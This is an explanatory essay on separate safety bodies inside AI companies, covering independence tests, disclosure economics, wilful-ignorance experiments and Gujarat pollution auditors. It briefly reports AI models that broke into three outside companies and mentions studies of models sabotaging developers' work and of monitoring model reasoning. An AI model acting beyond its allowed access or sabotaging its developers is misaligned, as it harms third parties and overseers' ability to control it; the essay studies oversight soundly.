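# Independent safety bodies inside AI companies, and the questions internal safety teams may leave unasked

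## Safety teams, separate safety bodies and what independence means

An internal safety team is a group of employees at an AI company who study or reduce the risks of the company's own models and report through its ordinary management. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have such teams. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the researchers able to evaluate the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. Critics argue that an internal team will tend not to ask what its employer would rather not know. Many of them propose a separate safety body, a unit inside the company that works on its risks but does not report through the managers whose work it examines.

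### What an internal safety team does

Much of a safety team's work is testing. Before a company releases a model, staff test whether it can help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards hold against users who try to get round them. Other staff research alignment, or how to make models behave as their developers intend. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, shows the range of this work. Korbak worked on why it had become harder to monitor the written reasoning of OpenAI's newest models. Wang co-led the programme of safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), and Balesni worked on tests for misaligned behaviour.

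Safety staff also write system cards and risk reports. A company publishes a system card with a new model to describe its tests and their results. David Robinson, whom thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports until he resigned. A risk report is more of an argument, in which the company sets out how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether its safeguards suffice. For example, one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covers the catastrophic risk that could come from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section from outside.

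Reporting lines vary, and companies change them often. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes OpenAI's as of October 2024. The Preparedness Team, which tracked dangerous capabilities, reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass a case up to the company's leadership and the board. Leadership chose what to do, and the board could overrule it. The chief executive appointed the group's members and chair after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and no rule protected members from removal. If the team saw a risk and the group did not, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board was supposed to be a counterweight to the chief executive, but it got its information from people the chief executive had picked.

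A company's management ultimately decides what its safety team studies and publishes, though custom can give staff considerable freedom. Korbak and colleagues write that at OpenAI they could disagree openly and that the company encouraged them to draw on independent safety organisations. They say this changed when they were dismissed, and they acknowledge that there are other versions of the events. Whichever version is right, management can withdraw a freedom that rests only on custom.

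### The kinds of separate body

Five arrangements go by names that newcomers easily mix up:

- A research institute within the company studies the wider effects of its products, using internal data, and publishes what it learns (the Anthropic Institute is one).
- Internal audit is a company unit that checks whether risk management works and reports to the board, not to senior management.
- A board committee is a group of directors who oversee safety on behalf of the whole board, as OpenAI's safety and security committee does.
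- A trust is a group of people with no financial stake in the company who hold some legal power over it, such as the power to elect directors.
- An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works within the company for a period, with access to internal material.

Whether an institute is separate depends on who directs it. If its head reports to the chief of product, it is an internal safety team, even if the company calls it an institute.

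*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses "internal audit" to mean the third line in the Three Lines Model, which is common in finance, rather than any check that a company carries out on itself. The first line builds and sells the product and is responsible for its risks. The second line, which presumably includes most internal safety teams, supports and challenges the first. Internal audit takes no part in running the business. It is needed because directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The chief auditor tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's reports on the size of risks.

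In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of a model's behaviour, of the systems around it (access controls, monitoring and incident response) and of governance, such as who may stop a release and who may override that decision. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management is adequate but, as Gomez and colleagues note, leaves open what form this assurance takes.

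All of these differ from an evaluator who only tests a model from outside, as METR did in September 2026 when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release. An outside tester can find out what the model does under the tester's own conditions, but generally not which tests the company considered and dropped, or what staff said to each other about a worrying result. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the hope that an embedded assessor can follow a model through its development and look into the decisions behind its behaviour.

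### Five tests of independence

Engineers in older industries have tried to define independence precisely. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, grades it by whether the reviewer is a different person from the author of the work, comes from outside the author's team, or comes from outside the author's department. Koopman, in *Independence and Safety*, a text about robotaxis, thinks this distance is not enough. A reviewer from another department may still fear for their job, be close friends with the author, or hold stock options that lose value if the launch slips. These are conflicts of interest, in which someone's pay, job or loyalty gives them a reason to prefer one finding, or no finding. Koopman therefore calls a review independent only if the reviewers are competent and have no substantive incentive towards a particular outcome, beyond their duty to use sound professional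 judgment.

That is a good definition for a reviewer who already has a question to answer. It has less to offer where the trouble lies in the choice of question, since a reviewer with no stake at all can still spend years on whatever management hands over. Five questions about a body cover the ground better:

1. Who sets its questions?
2. Who pays it, and who can dismiss it?
3. What may it see?
4. Who can block publication?
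5. Who must answer its findings?

A hypothetical company sells a chat assistant by monthly subscription. Five people on its safety team want to measure whether the assistant makes users dependent, meaning that users keep using it when they would rather stop, or get worse at things they used to manage alone. The team plans to recruit volunteers, pay a random half of them to go without the assistant for a month, and compare the two halves, using the usage logs to identify who was a heavy user beforehand.

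The head of research decides which questions the team studies by approving a plan each quarter. The dependence study competes for a place in that plan with a study needed for the next launch, on how users get round the safeguards. Nobody forbids the dependence study, but it is postponed to the following quarter, and then to the one after.

The team's funding comes from a division whose managers earn bonuses when subscribers return often. The study might show that some subscribers return because they are being harmed, so the people who fund the team, and can dismiss it, have a reason to hope it studies something else. The five researchers also own shares in the company. Caputo proposes to address these conflicts by having the board ratify appointments, protecting members against removal, and funding them from a source that does not depend on the company's growth. His model is the American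 independent agency. The Federal Reserve, for example, funds itself with interest from the securities it holds, and its governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms.

The team does very well on access because it works inside the company and has the logs. An outside tester with only the model could check whether the assistant flatters people or urges them to stay, but could not observe dependence, which develops in users over months. Even an embedded assessor might not have the data it needs. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff inside Anthropic are not allowed to see customer data, which presumably includes the kind of logs this study needs.

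Publication requires approval from the legal and communications departments, and either can refuse without giving a reason. The head of product doesn't have to answer the team and can proceed as planned. Koopman asks whether a negative assessment blocks the release, becomes a list of things to fix first, or can be ignored by senior management, and whether anyone records it. These questions apply here too.

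If the same five people moved into an institute with its own agenda and a fixed budget, they would probably run the study and might be able to publish it, but the head of product would still not have to reply. An internal auditor would examine how the company chooses which harms to measure rather than measure dependence, notice that one study had been delayed twice, and tell the board. Anthropic's institute has a related question on its agenda, how to detect a loss of critical thinking as people defer to AI (Anthropic, 2026), though listing the question does not mean a study has been finished. Anthropic developed that agenda with its trust and with staff across the company.

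Independence on these tests is a matter of degree, and doing better on one can mean doing worse on another. Gomez and colleagues observe that in-house auditors pose less of a security risk than an outside firm, but that people are more likely to doubt their independence. The tests also leave out competence, which Koopman rightly includes in his definition. An incompetent body could pass all five and still miss important problems, and Schuett warns that few people know both auditing and AI.

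### Two strengths of the argument

The case for a separate body has a weak and a strong version, and evidence that would settle one would not settle the other.

The weak form is that some important questions go unasked without a separate body. Schuett writes only that developers might not test for certain capabilities, and that an auditor could examine how they decide which tests to run. Hatheway extends the worry to academic researchers, who depend on corporate partnerships for computing power, and argues that this dependence shapes what they ask. By the same reasoning, a separate body that relies on the company for computing power and data may develop the same blind spots. Every organisation leaves some questions unasked, so supporting the weak form requires examples of important questions that the company could have studied, and some reason to think that a separate body would have taken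 them up.

In its strong form, the claim is that internal teams cannot be relied on to ask unwelcome questions of any kind. Caputo comes close to this, since the summary of his article describes teams without independence as "largely ineffective". Koopman argues that nobody should expect people to work routinely against their own incentives, but allows that individual cases may turn out well. Because the strong form is a claim about reliability, one brave internal study does not refute it.

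A standing practice of self-criticism would be stronger evidence, and there is some sign of one. In its review of a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk that models might sabotage their developer's work, METR lists among its materials an internal review of the same report by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. According to Schuett, Anthropic explicitly tasked a new team with showing how its alignment strategies could fail. A defender of the strong form can fairly reply that management asked for this criticism, and that the hard case is criticism it did not ask for, but this concedes that "any unwelcome question" is too broad. A company may dread learning that its model can help build a weapon and still badly need to know before someone else finds out. It has much less need to know whether its subscribers would be better off using the product less. If internal teams are unreliable,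 they are plausibly more so on questions like the second.

### Four failures that look alike from outside

Suppose the hypothetical study would have found that 8% of heavy users had tried to cut down and failed. There are four ways the public could end up no better off.

The company may never run the study, or may run it and leave the result on an internal drive. It may publish a softened answer, reporting that more than nine in ten heavy users had no failed attempt to cut down, which is true but misleading. Or it may publish the finding in full, under a plain title, and leave the product unchanged.

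Critics often treat the different powers AI companies hold over safety as one. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, object that the same companies evaluate their own safety, decide which failures matter and determine what the public should know. One of their examples shows that a company can fail at one of these without failing at another. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed at the time, and the company found the break-ins only when it went back through its records after a similar announcement from OpenAI. For months nobody had asked the right question of those records, but once somebody did, the company published the answer. Nothing in Freedman and Hadfield's account suggests that Anthropic had avoided looking. People also leave questions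 unasked because they didn't think of them, lacked a method or had more urgent work.

Each failure calls for a different protection. A right to publish does not help if a study never began, and a body that chooses its own questions may still produce reports that nobody acts on. Some failures are also easier to detect than others. Findings without effect are the easiest, since anyone can compare the report with the product. A suppressed study leaves a file that a whistleblower or court may reveal, and a softened one leaves earlier drafts. A question that nobody asked often leaves no record, or at most a rejected proposal. An assessor with full access to a company's documents could search them for months without noticing the gap, unless the assessor had already thought of the question.

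## Why, in theory, a company may leave a question unasked

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when a seller will find out how good its product is and tell buyers. Their models are about apples and diamonds rather than AI, but they show precisely when a company gains by not knowing something. Sociologists and management researchers better explain how a large organisation comes to avoid a question that nobody told it to avoid.

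### Why silence ought to look suspicious

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of closed boxes of apples. A box holds between zero and 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows the number. The seller may keep quiet or be vague, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, they should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller might as well print the true number.

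In the general version, a seller announces a set of possible qualities that must include the true one, say {q₃, q₆, q₇}, with q₇ the best. Buyers reason that a seller with q₇ would have announced q₇ alone, and that a seller with q₆ would then have announced q₆ alone, so the quality must be q₃. Economists call this process unravelling. The best sellers disclose their quality, which makes the silent ones look worse and gives the next best a reason to disclose theirs. Milgrom reached a similar result in the same year in *Good News and Bad News*.

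The argument doesn't depend on competition, but it does require claims that anyone can check easily. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which isn't. "The model failed this task in 100 attempts" is like the diamond's weight, while "the model is safe" is more like the doctor's claim. Where buyers can't verify quality, Grossman shows that a warranty against something they can observe, such as a breakdown, has the same effect as a checkable claim. AI companies' consumer terms usually offer the service "as is", with no such warranty.

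### What changes when the seller may not know

Dye's (1985) *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* dropped the assumption that buyers know the seller is informed. Suppose, in Grossman's apple example, that half of all sellers have counted their apples, that every number from zero to 100 is equally likely, and that buyers pay for the number they expect. A silent seller may be hiding a low count or may never have counted.

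Suppose buyers expect t apples in an unlabelled box. Sellers who have counted fewer than t keep quiet, so unlabelled boxes include both uncounted ones, which hold 50 apples on average, and hidden ones, which hold t/2 on average. The average across all unlabelled boxes must equal t, which gives t ≈ 41. A seller who has counted 30 apples can therefore say nothing and collect the price of 41. If 90% of sellers had counted, t would fall to 24.

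A company benefits financially when outsiders can't tell whether it has studied a question. If it ran a study and hid it, it can pass for a company that never ran one. It would lose much of this advantage if it had to publish a list of the studies it began, even without the results.

A company that does test can still choose a test that suits it. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) find that when sellers choose what information to generate, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. The later version, *Test Design*, gives the example of a doctoral student who submits a paper to a journal before looking for a job and will mention it if the journal invites a revision. The parallel in AI would be a company stating that a model stayed below a danger threshold without giving the score. The researchers also find that a planner could improve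 matters by raising the standard for a pass.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) shows that requiring companies to publish whatever they find can lead them not to test. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers can't see whether a seller has tested, and they suspect that a silent seller tested and disliked the result, so the seller does best to test and publish. When disclosure is mandatory, a silent seller who obeys the law can't have tested. Buyers then stop treating silence as bad news and pay the price of an average product, which the seller can get without testing. Unlike in Dye's model, where some sellers are ignorant by bad luck, any seller here could have tested, and buyers don't hold silence against them because of the disclosure law.

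Less testing isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to acquire information, some of which only lets them know something early and doesn't make anything more valuable. He concludes that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers, and that only buyers may need to be allowed to keep silent. A reply, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, shows that mandatory disclosure doesn't give the best outcome when owners already know more than buyers before they investigate. AI companies are usually in that position, because their staff work with a model for months before customers see it.

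In theory, penalties for withholding information can either reduce or increase disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, finds that a seller discloses less often as the damages for withholding rise, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more when the seller discloses nothing. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model a firm whose value changes over time and conclude that stricter law can give investors more information. The results differ because the models make different assumptions, and nobody has built a model of frontier AI that would show which result applies there.

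In all of these papers, the buyer ends up with the bad product, so bad news lowers the price. Much of the harm people fear from AI would instead fall on someone who bought nothing, such as a hospital whose network an attacker breaks into with a model's help. The model's price may not reflect that harm at all.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 20% chance of containing a flaw. If the company doesn't repair it, the flaw will cause $400 million of harm. The company would bear $80 million of this through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers, and other people would bear the remaining $320 million. A test costs $2 million and always finds the flaw if there is one. A repair costs $100 million, and the company has to make it if it knows about the flaw.

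Testing is worth this much to the company:

0.2 × (80 − 100) − 2 = −6

To society, including the company, it is worth:

0.2 × (400 − 100) − 2 = 58

The company is better off not testing, even though the test is cheap and would do a great deal of good. Making the test cheaper wouldn't help, because the company would lose 4 even if the test were free. The decision depends on s, the share of the harm that the company bears. The company tests only if 0.2 × (400s − 100) is more than 2, so s must exceed 27.5%, and here it is 20%. The company would also test voluntarily if the repair cost less than 70.

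The company has even less reason to test when its staff suspect a flaw. If they come to believe that the flaw has a probability of 0.5, testing is worth 148 to society but −12 to the company. As long as the repair costs the company more than the harm it would bear, its expected loss from testing grows with the probability of finding the flaw.

If a separate safety body chooses the test, other people gain 64 and the company loses 6, or 4 if the body pays for the test out of its own budget. The company would still prefer no test, so it might cut the body's budget, delay its access to the model or persuade it that something else is more urgent. Control of the agenda therefore helps a body little if its funding and access are insecure. A separate body can also test too much. If the probability of the flaw were only 0.005, each test would leave society 0.5 worse off on average, and a body that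 doesn't pay for its tests might not notice.

If the company may ignore the result, the benefit disappears. When it finds the flaw, it releases the model anyway, because a repair would cost it 100 and the harm would cost it only 80. The test has then cost 2 and achieved nothing, whoever ordered it. Publishing the result could change that. Suppose customers and courts treat a known flaw more harshly, so that ignoring it costs the company 130 instead of 80. The company will then make the repair, and society will regain the benefit of 58. But testing will again lose the company 6, so it won't test if it has the choice.

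In this example the duty to repair only increases the company's expected loss from testing, from 2 to 6. But the duty can change whether the company tests when the test has some other use. Suppose a clean result would bring in sales worth 5. A company that may bury a bad result expects to gain 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2, so it tests, while one that must act on a bad result expects 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (80 − 100) − 2 = −2, so it doesn't. The first company's test doesn't make other people any better off, since the company would leave the flaw in place.

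### How avoidance happens without an order

Hardly anyone in a company makes this calculation. In *Organizational Silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) describe how staff come to share a belief that raising problems is pointless or dangerous. They trace this belief partly to managers who fear negative feedback and assume that they know best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions at the top and give staff few ways to report bad news. Staff notice this and discuss it with each other. A researcher who has seen two colleagues' proposals fail may never write one of their own. Experiments on wilful ignorance show that people also avoid awkward information for private reasons.

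Reporting channels help with part of this problem. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* list three for its staff: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its safety commitments. These channels help employees who already have something to report, but are less useful when the problem is that nobody proposed a study.

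*Undone Science* (Frickel et al., 2010) examines the problem from outside the organisation. The title refers to research that social movements or civil society groups think is worth doing but that goes unfunded, incomplete or ignored. This happens because of who pays for research and what they want from it, even when no individual scientist behaves badly. AI companies have unusual power over which research gets done because they alone hold the usage logs. One weakness of the concept is that an advocacy group's list of neglected questions reflects the group's own priorities.

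The sociologist Linsey McGoey argues in *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012) that people can use ignorance to deny liability after a disaster. An executive who can truthfully say she didn't know about a danger is in a better position than one who has to explain why she knew and did nothing. That gives an organisation a reason to let staff a level or two below her keep worrying results to themselves, or to approve a study too small to find much.

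Lawyers have professional reasons to encourage the same habits. In American civil cases the other side can demand internal documents before trial, and an email in which an engineer guesses that a feature harms teenagers may become evidence that the company knew. Courts can award punitive damages against a company that consciously disregarded a danger, which is how the cost of ignoring a flaw rises from 80 to 130 in the worked example. A careful lawyer may therefore tell staff not to speculate about harm in writing, and not to begin a study unless the company is ready to act on it. This advice protects the company and is hard to call improper, but it may mean that nobody checks for harm.

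A company may also leave a question unasked because the answer would be dangerous. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, OpenAI has told staff not to give its models certain cryptography problems, because a breakthrough could endanger the whole internet.

### Conflicts of interest in December 2026

Equity is the largest financial conflict of interest. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, its employees held about $232 billion in equity, or an average of roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 people, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. Individual holdings vary, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* points out. The figure also leaves out what staff must pay to exercise their options, but at an average of $2.91 a share, that reduces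 it by only about 2%. The safety researchers' holdings are not public.

Most of this wealth still depends on the future share price. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. The co-founders must wait up to 365 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that many employees must schedule their sales in advance. This limits trading on inside information, but the employees still want a high price. Anthropic matches gifts of shares to charity, at three to one for staff who joined before 17 May 2024. Giving shares away removes some of the selfish motive, but an employee who has pledged half her shares to buy malaria nets still has a reason to hope that the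 launch goes well.

Large investors and large spending commitments add pressure on a company. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%. Amazon is also Anthropic's lender, cloud provider, customer and competitor, as Grandhi (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

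OpenAI filed a confidential prospectus in June and expects to list in 2027, but has set no date. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 3 December the company's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that "time-discounted revenue" would be its north star. The previous measure was weekly users. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says he wants most projects to aim for results in about six months. Annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below the internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

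In the memo, Brockman also tells staff to resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission" and promises to build safety into everything the company does, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. It is unclear whether the six-month aim covers safety research. If it does, a study of harms that take two years to appear will be hard to justify.

Promotion involves less money but may influence the work more steadily. A manager can see a safeguard that shipped on time, but not the study a researcher might have run instead. The person who decides the promotion may also be responsible for the product the researcher would criticise in that study.

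A researcher who owns no shares still needs the company's models and computing power. A safety experiment uses chips that could be serving customers or training the next model, and Brockman's memo says greater efficiency lets OpenAI "put compute to revenue-generating purposes". An experiment that needs a lot of computing power therefore needs someone in management to back it.

Moving the same people into a separate safety body would remove some of these conflicts and leave others:

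| Conflict | What it discourages | After a move to a separate body |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Findings that could delay a launch or lower the share price | Stays, unless staff give up their shares |
| Promotion | Slow studies, and criticism of a manager's product | Goes, if the body decides its own promotions |
| Models and computing power | Large experiments, and work on unreleased models | Stays, unless the body has a guaranteed allocation |
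| Loyalty to colleagues | Findings that embarrass friends | Weakens over time, perhaps along with access to informal news |

### Reasons to look

The same calculation can favour testing. Liability is the most direct way to raise the company's share of the harm above the 27.5% in the example. Not knowing about a danger is also a weaker defence than the lawyers' caution suggests, because negligence law in many countries covers dangers that a reasonable company would have discovered. A company that skipped an obvious test may have to pay for the harm and may also look careless.

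Reputation can have the same effect. Klein and Leffler (1981) argue in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that customers pay extra to a firm they trust, and that the firm keeps its quality up as long as that future income is worth more than the one-off gain from cheating. AI companies seem exposed to this pressure. Usage-based billing accounted for 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and Grandhi notes that many of its customers have no long-term contract and can cut their use as competing models improve. Reputation has this effect only if customers eventually notice a fault and blame the right company for it.

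Companies do sometimes act on a finding that costs them money. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its policies brought in 5–7% of its revenue between January and September 2026, and it cut them off in August. That share of its nine-month revenue is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. This is one case, and the estimate doesn't show how early Anthropic could have found these customers, but a company that cared only about revenue would have acted more slowly.

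Staff can leave, and a few are very hard to replace. WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted it was developing AI safely. The company they started now earns more than OpenAI. Employees who stay also have some power, as Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026) shows. A company known for burying results would probably find it harder to hire good safety researchers.

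Fear of an accident also gives employees and investors a reason to look for dangerous flaws. An employee with $44 million in shares has a strong financial interest in preventing a disaster that would make them worthless, and also doesn't want to live through one. Investors' losses are limited to the company's value, so they lose no more if a catastrophe that ruins the company is ten times as large. But a company worth $1.5 trillion still has a strong incentive to look for a ruinous flaw that it could repair for a few hundred million. This incentive is weaker if the only remedy is to stop building such models, because that might cost about as much as the company is worth.

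Ownership may also protect managers who want to investigate. Anthropic's seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes, and its trust elects four of the seven directors, so public shareholders can't outvote the founders. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO*. But the founders are among the people with most to lose from a falling share price, with about $19.9 billion each at stake, though they have pledged to give away 80% of it.

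In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing while warning of safety risks (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (quoted in Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). A delayed listing is better evidence of concern about safety than a statement, because the company gives something up, but an uncertain economy gave OpenAI another reason to wait.

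### Which questions the theory predicts companies will avoid

These reasons to investigate are strong for some questions and nearly absent for others. A company should be keen to study harm that would be sudden and easy to trace to its model, that would hurt the company or its paying customers, and that it could fix without losing sales. Leaks of customers' data and attacks that get round a model's safeguards fit this description. A company should also be keen to do much of the work on whether a model could help someone build a weapon, as long as a filter or an access restriction is an adequate remedy.

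The theory predicts that a company will avoid a question when the harm is slow, falls on people who aren't customers, or is so mixed up with the effects of other companies' products that nobody could tell whose fault it was. It predicts more avoidance if the remedy would reduce sales or delay a launch, if outsiders can't tell whether the company has looked, and if staff already suspect the answer. The question of whether an assistant makes its users dependent meets nearly all of these conditions, and the question of whether a launch schedule leaves enough time for testing plausibly does too. The prediction is less clear for the question of whether a company's whole approach to alignment could fail on much stronger models, because the company has every reason to fear that failure but may have no remedy it can afford.

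Company researchers may neglect a question simply because it is difficult, in which case they should take it up once somebody publishes a workable method. If companies are instead avoiding the question, academics will use the method as far as they can get the data, while the companies that hold the data keep working on other things.

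## Experiments on wilful ignorance and on who pays the assessor

Economic theory explains why a company may gain from not knowing something, but experiments are needed to measure how many people will turn down awkward information without being ordered to, and how much an assessor's findings depend on who is paying. Researchers have tested the first mostly on students and online workers, and the second on pollution auditors and forensic psychologists. Applying the results to AI companies takes some inference.

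### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked participants to choose between two options. Option A paid the chooser $6 and option B paid $5. The choice also decided whether a second, anonymous participant got $5 or $1, and this depended on which of two equally likely versions of the game they were playing:

| | Conflicting version | Harmless version |
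|---|---|---|
| Option A | Chooser $6, other person $1 | Chooser $6, other person $5 |
| Option B | Chooser $5, other person $5 | Chooser $5, other person $1 |

In a comparison group, everyone knew they were in the conflicting version, and 74% gave up a dollar so that the other person would get $5. The remaining participants didn't know which version they were in. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't. In the conflicting version, only 37% of these participants chose the fair option, and everyone who had stayed ignorant took the $6. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people in the comparison group had been fair mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

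People may also leave the button unclicked because a click takes a little effort and delays the payment, or because they tend to judge a harmful omission less harshly than a harmful act. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, therefore replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the other person's payoffs and one that didn't. Everyone had to open one or the other, and the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen which. Slightly more than half still opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and fair choices in the conflicting version fell from 78% to 22%. The experiment was small, because only half of the 54 students made a choice and the others just received money, but the effect was in the same direction.

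In *Ignorance by choice* (2023), Vu, Soraperra and colleagues pooled experiments of this type, covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. They found that 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they got it automatically, which Vu summarises as a fall from 55% to 39%.

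Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, found that the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 published studies. They also list experiments that found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants and some about donations to charity. Part of the ignorance isn't wilful, because some people don't pay attention or don't think ahead. The best evidence of a motive is that people readily click past a screen hiding the information when ignorance would give them no excuse for being selfish.

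### What makes people look

According to Grossman and Hua, people look at information more often when it is cheap and when being fair costs them less. They look less often under time pressure. Defaults also matter a great deal. In one experiment, ignorance was most common when participants had to act to get the information, less common when they had to choose either way, and least common when they had to act to avoid it. Appeals to conscience have worked less well. Attempts to arouse empathy made no difference, and neither did calling the selfish choice corrupt. Vu suspects that heavy moral emphasis may even backfire because it threatens people's self-image.

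By analogy, a company would leave fewer questions unasked if proposed safety studies went ahead by default and a manager could stop one only in writing. This is only a plausible guess, because the people in these experiments were not running companies.

How often a company investigates a risk also depends on how many people must approve the study. Suppose each of three people has a 40% chance of preferring not to know, independently of the others. If all three must approve a study, the chance that it goes ahead is 0.6³, or about 22%. If any one of them can start it alone, the chance is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real managers influence each other and the 40% comes from a game played for a few dollars.

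An important limitation of the experiments for AI companies is that participants are given the question. They know that another person might be harmed and can see the button that will reveal whether that is so. In a company, somebody first has to think of the question, and we can't learn from the experiments how often people fail to, or whether self-interest contributes.

It's also unclear whether safety researchers would do better or worse than the participants. They chose a job looking for harm, and they have colleagues who may notice if they don't look. But they may have millions of dollars in shares at stake, while the participants had one dollar.

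### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most informative experiment on assessors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors visit in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollutants, and report to the plant and to the state's pollution control board.

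The scheme had reasonable safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants that reported a price paid 24,000 rupees on average (about $480). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

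Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, spent two years testing a different arrangement with the board. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Roughly half, chosen at random, got a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A plant could no longer shop around for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
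2. A central pool paid each auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. This was enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit, and it didn't depend on pleasing the plant.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges took a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

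Towards the end of the second year, the college staff also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors' readings had little relation to the college staff's repeat measurements at the same plants. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat measurements. Readings just under the limit were convenient to invent because they passed without looking suspiciously low. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, but the repeat measurements put 59% over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

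The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement probably didn't come from more honest firms joining the scheme. But false reporting didn't stop. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' readings for particles still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

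About six months after the last audit, plants under the new system polluted less than those under the old, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The limit was 30, and the average among plants whose waste water got no further treatment was 191. Nearly all the improvement was in water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

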